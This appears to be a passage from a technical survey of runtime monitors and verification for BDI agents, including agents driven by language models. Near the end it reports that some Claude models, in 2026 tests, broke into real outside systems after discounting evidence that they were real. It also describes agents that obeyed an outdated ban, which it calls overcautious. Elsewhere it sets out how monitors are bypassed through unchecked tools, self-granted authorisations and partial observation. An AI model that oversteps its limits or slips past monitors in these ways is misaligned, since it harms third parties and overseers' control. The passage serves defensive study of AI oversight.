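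Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that both monitors share. If the company wrote "10 hours" instead of "10 minutes" into R1, two monitors that applied the rule exactly as written would both permit an isolation nine hours after the approval. Kahani and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind by giving a language model the text of the GDPR articles and asking it to judge 251 violations independently. The model agreed with their definitions in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent, where the law leaves more room for interpretation.

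Kekatos and colleagues also tested how often an agent still completes its task when a monitor blocks some of its actions. A simple planner that didn't know the rules for sharing medical records had to organise 400 evacuations. Without the monitor, the planner broke a rule in 77% of the evacuations and delivered the record in all of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85%. The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 evacuations. In 248 of these the planner found a lawful alternative, and in the other 60 no permitted hospital was within reach.

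Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Their monitor took about 5 microseconds per event. In Ferrando's tests, adding one simple monitor to an action took about 0.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that receives telemetry every 30 seconds.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

Blocking an action depends on more than a correct verdict. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every breach under four conditions:

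1. Every relevant action passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor handles actions one at a time, so nothing changes between its check and the action.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejected action really doesn't happen, and neither does any action while the monitor is out of order.

The fourth condition means the company has to choose what happens when the monitor crashes. If it blocks every action, as the proof requires, the agent can't isolate db-4 during a leak, even with the manager's approval.

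Kekatos and colleagues found that the first condition can easily fail. Their monitor stopped the agent from opening a data channel through which a medical record could reach an unauthorised partner. But three other tools could also put a record in a new place, and the monitor didn't check them, so the agent could copy the record directly to the partner. They discovered this only after finishing the rest of their evaluation, and then repeated all the measurements. They now have an automatic test that tries to put a record in the wrong place with every tool that could do so.

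Plan C exposes the same kind of gap. A monitor that checks only for the command "isolate" will miss a command to shut down the switch. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, describes the general difficulty developers face in correctly connecting the abstract events in rules to the concrete actions a system performs. For R1, the company could place the monitor at the network equipment and have it look up which servers each command would disconnect. The monitor would then catch plan C even though nobody had thought of it.

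The same audit found that the evacuation agent could grant itself the authority to release a record, and then release it. Kekatos and colleagues solved this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any that came from the agent. The server agent's monitor needs the same protection, because a mistaken or hijacked agent that can write to the store of approvals can satisfy R1 without a manager's approval. C-Trace likewise accepts consent only from the company's official consent system, so it doesn't count a customer message such as "I already consented yesterday" as consent.

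### Monitors that see only part of what happens

A monitor with incomplete information can give a wrong verdict even if it contains no mistakes. Ferrando states exactly when the information is sufficient: whenever two histories look the same to the monitor, the rule must give the same answer for both. In symbols, if *obs*(τ) is what the monitor receives from a history τ, and *b*(τ) is the correct answer, then

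obs(τ) = obs(τ′) must imply b(τ) = b(τ′)

If the monitor receives "approval given" without the server's name, it cannot distinguish an approval for db-4 followed by the isolation of db-4 from an approval for db-4 followed by the isolation of db-5. R1 permits the first sequence and forbids the second, so no monitor with only this information can always be right.

Ferrando tested a similar case in which each incident report needed an approval for its own incident. Two of the eight requests to publish reports were lawful.

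| What the monitor received | Unlawful reports published (of 6) | Lawful reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| all events, with the incident's identity | 0 | 0 |
| all events, without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| reports but not approvals | 0 | 2 |

If a message is lost, the monitor may block a lawful isolation because it missed an approval, or permit an unlawful one because it missed a withdrawal. Numbering the messages makes a gap detectable, but doesn't reveal what is missing. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of step when this happens, so that it doesn't continue unnoticed with an outdated history. For R1, the monitor could then query the approval system's current state before permitting anything.

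Misclassified information causes similar errors. C-Trace relies on another component to recognise which kinds of personal data a message contains. When this component worked perfectly, C-Trace stopped every violation in the tests. Kahani and colleagues then made it overlook each kind of data at random. When it overlooked 10%, up to 12% of the violations of a given type got through, depending on the application. When it overlooked half, up to 60% did. Violations of purpose limitation never got through, because C-Trace checks the purpose of an action without using this component. In a separate test, they made the component report data that wasn't there at a rate of 10%, and C-Trace raised false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations.

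Monitoring is therefore more reliable when a rule depends on easily recorded facts than when it depends on interpretation. For the server agent, "no approval in the last 10 minutes" is an easily recorded fact, whereas identifying "a leak of customer data" requires interpretation.

### Watching the assumptions behind a proof

Besides checking rules, a monitor can check whether an earlier proof still applies. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) develops this check for BDI agents verified with Agent Java PathFinder. Excluding unlikely inputs, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, makes the proof faster but riskier to rely on. If the program crashes when someone presses both pedals, the proof will succeed even though the car can fail.

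In their method, the engineer writes down the assumptions once, in a simple language. A program translates them into a specification that serves as the model of the surroundings during the proof and as a monitor afterwards, so the proof and the monitor always use the same assumptions. If a real driver presses both pedals, the monitor reports that the car has left the conditions that the proof covers.

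For the server agent, the proof of R1 covered 16 combinations of four facts at each reading. Assuming that an unreachable server can't be leaking would remove 4 of these combinations and, over five readings, reduce the number of possible histories from about a million (16⁵) to about 249,000 (12⁵). The assumption would be false if an intruder cut the agent's connection to db-4 and leaked data through the server's other connections. The monitor would raise an alarm at the first reading that showed a leak on an unreachable server.

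Such an alarm means that the proof no longer guarantees that the agent will follow R1, but the agent hasn't necessarily broken it. The company needs a safe response, such as handing control of db-4 to a person. It helps if the monitor reports which assumption has failed, because a late message and a possible intruder call for different responses. The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) does this for robots.

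The monitor's alarms also need checking. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that a program often receives its inputs through a software library that changes their format, so a monitor inside the program might raise an alarm about something that never happened outside. They add a proof before deployment that each alarm would correspond to a real violation of the monitored assumption.

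A monitor can't check some assumptions if it receives only the same telemetry as the agent. It can detect that readings contradict each other, but not that they are all wrong. To check that "every production server is in the inventory", it would need another source, such as a record of which servers customers have connected to.

### Checking goals as well as actions

All these monitors could supervise any kind of program. A BDI agent stores its goals and intentions as data, so a monitor can also flag a prohibited goal or intention before the agent acts on it.

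Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes rules of this kind that run inside the agent. Whenever the agent is about to attempt an action or a goal, it looks for two types of rule about it. A "solve" rule gives conditions that have to hold before the agent may proceed, and a "solve_not" rule gives conditions under which it may not. The company could write R1 either way (again as an illustration):

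```
solve_not( isolate(S) )   if  production(S), not approved(S)

solve( isolate(S) )       if  spare(S)
solve( isolate(S) )       if  approved(S)
```

The "solve" version is safer when a server is missing from the inventory, because it requires positive evidence that the server is a spare or that its isolation is approved.

Costantini also describes constraints that the agent checks at regular intervals, each with an optional repair. One of them covers goals that the agent has picked up through learning or from its surroundings. Read literally, the formula drops such a goal unless the designer specified it and the user approved it, but the explanation suggests that either condition may be enough. The server agent's goal of stopping leaks comes from its designers, and no user has approved it. Under the literal reading, the agent would drop both the goal and R2.

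Checking at intervals saves computing time but can miss violations. Costantini gives the example of a stock that must never fall below a certain level. It could fall too low and recover between two checks, so the designer has to check more often or set a higher minimum. A higher minimum works for quantities that change gradually, but a server is either isolated or not, so there is no earlier level to check for. If the server agent checks its goals every 30 seconds, it can adopt a forbidden goal and act on it within 10 seconds, between two checks. The company therefore still needs a monitor that checks each isolation before allowing it. That monitor should run outside the agent, because a fault or an intruder that corrupts the agent's goals could also disable the checks inside it.

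For R1, a check on goals is most useful as a warning. Intending to isolate db-4 breaks no rule, and an agent that dropped the intention whenever it lacked an approval could never prepare for one. If the agent adopts plan B at 14:02, the monitor can detect that the agent will need an approval and page the duty manager then, instead of waiting to block the isolation several minutes later.

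## Agents whose beliefs or plans come from a language model

So far, programmers have written the server agent's plans, and fixed code has turned its telemetry into beliefs. A language model could take over either job. It can interpret a message such as "go ahead with db-4, but let the backup finish first", and it can propose a plan for a fault that no programmer foresaw. But the model's mistakes are hard to predict, so the company needs to know which of its earlier checks still work.

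Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that build machine learning into BDI agents or similar designs, and 50 of these use language models. Of the 98 papers, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning or both. Only 7 deal with belief revision, and most of those convert sensor output into beliefs without resolving conflicts between old beliefs and new ones. R1 depends on resolving such conflicts whenever a manager withdraws an approval.

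### Turning messages into beliefs

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, present ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing BDI agents in ordinary language. The agents' source code stays the same, and a translator sits between them and the user:

1. The translator asks the agent for its vocabulary, meaning its beliefs, its triggers and the conditions in its plans.
2. It finds the item in this vocabulary that is closest in meaning to the user's sentence. If nothing is close enough, it tells the user that it did not understand.
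3. A language model classifies the sentence as information, a question or a request.
4. The model fills in the details, and the translator sends the finished message to the agent.

The agent then runs its normal BDI cycle, in which information becomes a belief and a request becomes a goal. Its intentions are still ordinary plans that a person can inspect, and they still determine what it does.

The translation is the weak point. Gatti and colleagues tested it with small models that run on a laptop. Step 2 found the right item in 82.9% of trials and step 3 chose the right type of message in 63.6%, but step 4 produced exactly the right content in only 25.2%. Type and content were both right in 17.5%. The best models reached over 90% for the type and 45% for the content. Some content errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which simple code could fix. Larger models would probably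 do better.

In one common error, the model sometimes mistook a question for information because the sentence contained the word "tell". This matters a lot for R1 because "Tell me if the isolation of db-4 is approved" could become the statement that it is approved. The agent would then believe in an approval that nobody gave, even though every sensor was working. Jason, which ChatBDI uses, labels such beliefs with their source, so an engineer can make R1 ignore approvals that arrive through the chat.

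### Testing a plan's conditions in plain language

NatBDI, the design of Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, keeps both beliefs and plans in English. One of the illustrative agent's plans might look like this:

```
IF your task is to stop the leak on db-4
CONSIDERING db-4 is leaking
  AND the duty manager has approved the isolation of db-4
THEN:
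save the logs of db-4,
isolate db-4
```

A language model compares every condition with every belief and judges whether the belief implies the condition. With B for the beliefs, C for the conditions and nli for the model's yes-or-no judgement, the agent may choose the plan if

⋀_(c in C) ⋁_(b in B) nli(b, c)

In words, each condition needs at least one belief that implies it.

This makes mistakes more likely as the belief store grows. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one in a hundred unrelated pairs, and the agent has 40 beliefs. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one belief wrongly supports the approval condition is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The test also uses one belief at a time, so the agent can't combine "the manager approved this at 14:03" with "it is now 14:14" to work out that the approval has lapsed. Ordinary code has to calculate the approval's age and store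 it as a separate belief.

If no plan fits, NatBDI uses a policy learned by trial and error, which supplies one action at a time. Ichida and colleagues tested the whole design in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science. At melting substances, the agent scored 0.03 out of 1 with the learned policy alone and 0.67 when it also had 13 human-written plans. In an easier task, finding a non-living thing, 30 plans raised the score from 0.66 to 0.98.

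Even when the agent had all 13 plans, the learned policy chose 44% of its actions in the melting task and did not improve the score. These actions would especially worry a company because they don't come from a written plan. When the policy chooses an action, the agent stores only that action as its intention, so an inspector can see what the agent is about to do but not what the action is meant to lead to.

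The choice of language model also made a large difference. With the same 13 plans, the agent scored 0.23 with the smallest model and 0.67 with the largest. On a standard test of such judgements, the smallest model was right in 82.2% of cases and the largest in 90.8%. A melting plan contains several sub-goals, and one wrong judgement can stop the agent from reaching the rest.

### Letting a model write the plans

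In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let an agent request new plans from a language model, for instance when the agent's plan library has none for a goal. The agent sends the model its beliefs, goals, existing plans and available actions, and adds the resulting plans to its library. The new plans should reuse the agent's existing goals and beliefs. They may introduce new goals and beliefs, but may use only actions already available to the agent.

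In one example, an agent on a grid has to reach its home. Under suitable plans, the agent would stop if it is already home, move there if home is in a neighbouring square, and otherwise pick a random free direction, move and try again. "Pick a random free direction" is an invented goal, so the agent also queries the model for a plan to achieve it.

The ban on unknown actions helps with R1, because if every isolation has to go through an action that checks for approval, the check also applies to generated plans. Invented beliefs are riskier. Suppose the model writes a plan that isolates a server "if not under_investigation(S)". If nothing in the company's telemetry ever produces that belief, and the agent treats missing beliefs as false, the condition is always true, so it never prevents an isolation even though the plan looks cautious to a human reader. An engineer can guard against this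 by rejecting any plan whose conditions use a belief that no part of the system can supply.

### Keeping only the vocabulary

Other designs use BDI terms without a BDI program. Ciatto and colleagues describe one called BDIPrompting, which arranges a prompt under the headings of beliefs, desires and intentions and asks a language model for a plan. Agiollo and Omicini also count designs that never mention beliefs, such as Reflexion, in which a model's notes on what it has learned from feedback serve as its belief base.

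Changing a belief is harder in such a system. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no real "tell" operation. If a prompt names a company's new chief executive, the model can use the name for that session, but its stored knowledge stays the same, so the next user doesn't get the correction. A lasting change requires expensive retraining. Developers can store the correction outside the model and add it to every prompt, but this only works if the model uses it.

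The same applies to intentions. A person can read the paragraph headed "intentions", but the model generates its next action as new text, and no interpreter ensures that the action matches those intentions.

| Design | What the model does | Stored intention that a person can inspect | Does it determine the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | translates messages | an ordinary BDI plan | yes |
| NatBDI | judges whether a plan's conditions hold | a plan in English, or one learned action | yes |
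| Ciatto and colleagues | writes new plans | an ordinary BDI plan | yes, once the agent has chosen it |
| BDI-style prompting | everything | a paragraph of text | not necessarily |

### Which guarantees survive

A fixed check on an action works the same way whoever wrote the plan. David and colleagues designed a monitor for penetration tests whose guarantee requires no assumptions about the agent, so it also holds for an agent run by a language model. A check at the network equipment can likewise enforce R1 for every disconnection that passes through it. A check on a whole plan is just as reliable for the steps it can read, but it can't assess a step such as "ask the model what to do next".

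A proof over a plan library is easier to invalidate. As *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes, BDI languages typically use plans that a programmer supplied before the program ran, so Agent Java PathFinder can try them all. If a language model adds plan D at 14:06, the proof applies only to the agent as it was at 14:05. The company can repeat the proof or require generated plans to use an isolation goal that engineers have already verified. The summaries that warn of a plan's possible effects may also stop working, because they don't allow recursion and the grid agent's third plan posts its own goal again.

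If the language model writes only beliefs, more of the proof still holds. The proof of R1 covered all 16 combinations of four facts at each reading, so it holds for any combination the model might produce, provided that the model can't add a fifth fact and the plans stay the same. But the proof protects real servers only if the agent's beliefs about approvals are true, and a model can make them false without any sensor fault. The formula for stale beliefs doesn't cover these errors, because it assumes that a belief starts out true and becomes false later. Suppose a model that translates messages into beliefs produces a false approval from one in every 200 messages about approvals, and the agent receives ten such messages a week. The agent will then acquire two or three false approvals a year while its proof remains valid.

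Test results also lose some of their value. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which are weaker for such agents. One is that the system in service is the system that was tested. An agent that accumulates memories changes from week to week even if nobody updates it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support broad claims about such a system but can support narrower ones, such as claims about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. They also suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires.

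### Knowing about a change and acting on it

A language-model agent can have the right information and still act on the old. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers buried both remarks in a long chat history and asked three questions:

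- *Direct:* does the user still commute by bicycle?
- *With a false premise:* since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- *Practical:* can you suggest a commute for this week?

Half of the results are for cases where a fact gets a new value, such as when someone moves to another city. The other half are for cases where a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Each pair of figures in the table gives the two results in that order.

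| System | Direct (%) | False premise (%) | Practical (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro, the best model without extra memory software, usually answered correctly when asked directly whether a fact had changed, but it accepted the outdated premise in most questions that contained one. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

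The server agent could face the same problem. Suppose that at 14:03 the manager approves isolating db-4, and at 14:08 she writes, "Oh, that traffic is the backup I moved last night." She hasn't explicitly withdrawn the approval. A model might answer correctly if someone asked whether db-4 still needs isolating, yet isolate it anyway when a colleague writes, "Since db-4 has to come offline, please start now."

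An agent can retrieve new information and still answer incorrectly. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that found the newer remark in 67.8% of the practical cases. Even when it found the remark, the answer was wrong 78.6% of the time. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old one alongside it, but marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

Their prototype, CUPMEM, decides at that moment whether each related memory is still usable, outdated, replaced or unresolved, and searches for memories that the change might affect indirectly. This labelling resembles a belief store with a value for "unknown". CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the practical questions remained difficult.

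Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found a similar failure in agents that do simulated household tasks. An agent may see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. To find out what such an agent "believed", the researchers added a yes-or-no question to its history and compared the scores the model gave to the two answers:

A = y × [(score for yes − score for no) − (the same difference without the history)]

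Here y is +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if "no" is correct, so a positive A means the history moves the model towards the correct answer. For instance, if the correct answer is "yes" and the difference is −3 with the history and −1 without it, A is −2.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. On average, A was close to zero before the agent's previous action. It became clearly negative once the agent had acted and expected a certain result, and it stayed negative after the agent saw the actual result. They call this "belief inertia". A server agent with the same tendency might send an isolation command, receive a report that db-4 is still online, and carry on as if the leak had stopped. The researchers selected cases in which the agents had failed, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

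Agents succeeded more often when the prompt included a correct description of the situation. The proposed practical remedy is for the agent to write down what it expects, compare that with what it observes, and then update a written belief. Success rates rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points for agents trained to do this and 3.3 points for agents that were only instructed to do it.

In both studies, the model was given the correction. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, examined what happens when an agent has to look for it. Each agent inherited six one-line memories and could open the source records of two before making a business decision. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A newer record, filed with the memory's source, withdrew this ban.

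In the main run, agents opened the relevant record only 20.1% of the time, less than the 33% expected from choosing two records at random. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory and left the rest, they opened it 66.9% of the time. Agents apparently treated a firm rule in memory as settled. As a result, 77.3% of decisions in the main run followed the withdrawn ban, as did 74.7% in each of two further runs.

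All 32 agents that chose to open the record decided in line with the current version, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not open it. When the experimenter used one of the two checks to open the record for the agents, 145 of 150 decided in line with the current version. Ten other models showed the same pattern. Showing the date of each memory's latest record had no clear effect, but instructing agents to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked as well as opening the record for them.

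These agents were too cautious because they obeyed a ban that no longer applied. Nakayashiki didn't test the opposite mistake, in which an agent relies on a withdrawn approval. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memories, where a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end. They found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving such records than on controlling or revoking them.

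Nakayashiki's agents followed a correction almost every time they saw it, while those in STALE often didn't. The most likely reason is that Nakayashiki's archive marked the newer record as current, whereas in STALE the model had to infer the conflict, although the two studies also used different models. For R1, this suggests that the manager should withdraw an approval with an explicit command that names the approval, and that ordinary software should fetch its current status before each isolation. That way, the model doesn't have to notice the change or decide whether to check.

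### A permission that rested on a false belief

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems while still relying on a false description of their situation. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In its September 2026 assessment of these incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

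These models were not BDI programs and had no separate store of beliefs and intentions for a checker to read, but their mistake has a familiar structure. Attacking the systems was acceptable only if they were simulated. The models got that belief from their instructions and did not abandon it when the evidence turned against it.

An explicit belief store would not have prevented this by itself. A BDI agent that starts with the belief "simulated(target)" can be proved to attack only targets it believes to be simulated, and still attack a real one. But the store would have made the belief visible, and a rule could have specified how to handle contrary evidence. For example, any sign of a real system could change the belief to "unknown" and suspend permission to attack until a person has checked. A barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, such as a network that lets the agent reach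 only a fixed list of test addresses, is safer still.

### Do stated intentions control the agent?

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues for keeping an explicit BDI layer around a language model. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but separate software decides which to adopt, monitors whether their conditions still hold, and decides when the agent must reconsider. In Nowaczyk's example, an agent diagnoses overheating batteries in a fleet of vehicles. The model suggests a cause and a response, and other components check the proposed commands against the rules and test them in a simulation. The agent may reduce a vehicle's power, which is a reversible step, only after these checks pass. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person.

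Nowaczyk offers this as a design argument and reports no tests. Two other systems provide some indirect support: NatBDI improved with explicit plans, and CUPMEM improved with explicit labels for outdated memories. But those experiments measured completed tasks and correct answers, not how often an agent kept a rule.

The main objection is that a model's stated intentions may not drive its behaviour. It could write "I will wait for the manager's approval" and then send the command to isolate db-4. The STALE results show this kind of gap for beliefs, because the same model could report a change correctly and then answer as if it hadn't happened. None of these studies tested whether a model's stated intentions match its actions.

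How serious this is depends on what carries out the intention. In Ciatto and colleagues' design, the BDI interpreter executes the stored plan step by step. The model's reasons for proposing the plan may be hidden, but the plan still determines the agent's next action. That is enough for R1, which restricts what the agent does regardless of its reasons. With BDI-style prompting, the company would be relying on the model to do what it wrote.

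Wang and colleagues' remedy for belief inertia is one intermediate case. The model receives its own written belief in place of the full history, so information about earlier events reaches it only through text that a person can read and correct. The written belief therefore influences the model's next action but doesn't determine it.

The company can test any such design by editing the stored intention. If an engineer changes "isolate db-4" to "wait" in a test system and the agent isolates the server anyway, the stored intention doesn't control what the agent does, and a checker shouldn't rely on it. An agent whose interpreter executes the stored plan will pass this test.

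A plan can pass the check, however, and still leave the important decision to the model. Suppose the plan has a single step, "have the model fix db-4", and the model can send any command to the network. A checker finds nothing in that step that breaks R1, and the interpreter executes it as written. The model then shuts down the switch that db-4 shares with three other servers. To prevent this, the engineer has to divide the plan into steps small enough for the rules to apply to them, and give the model no other way to reach the network.
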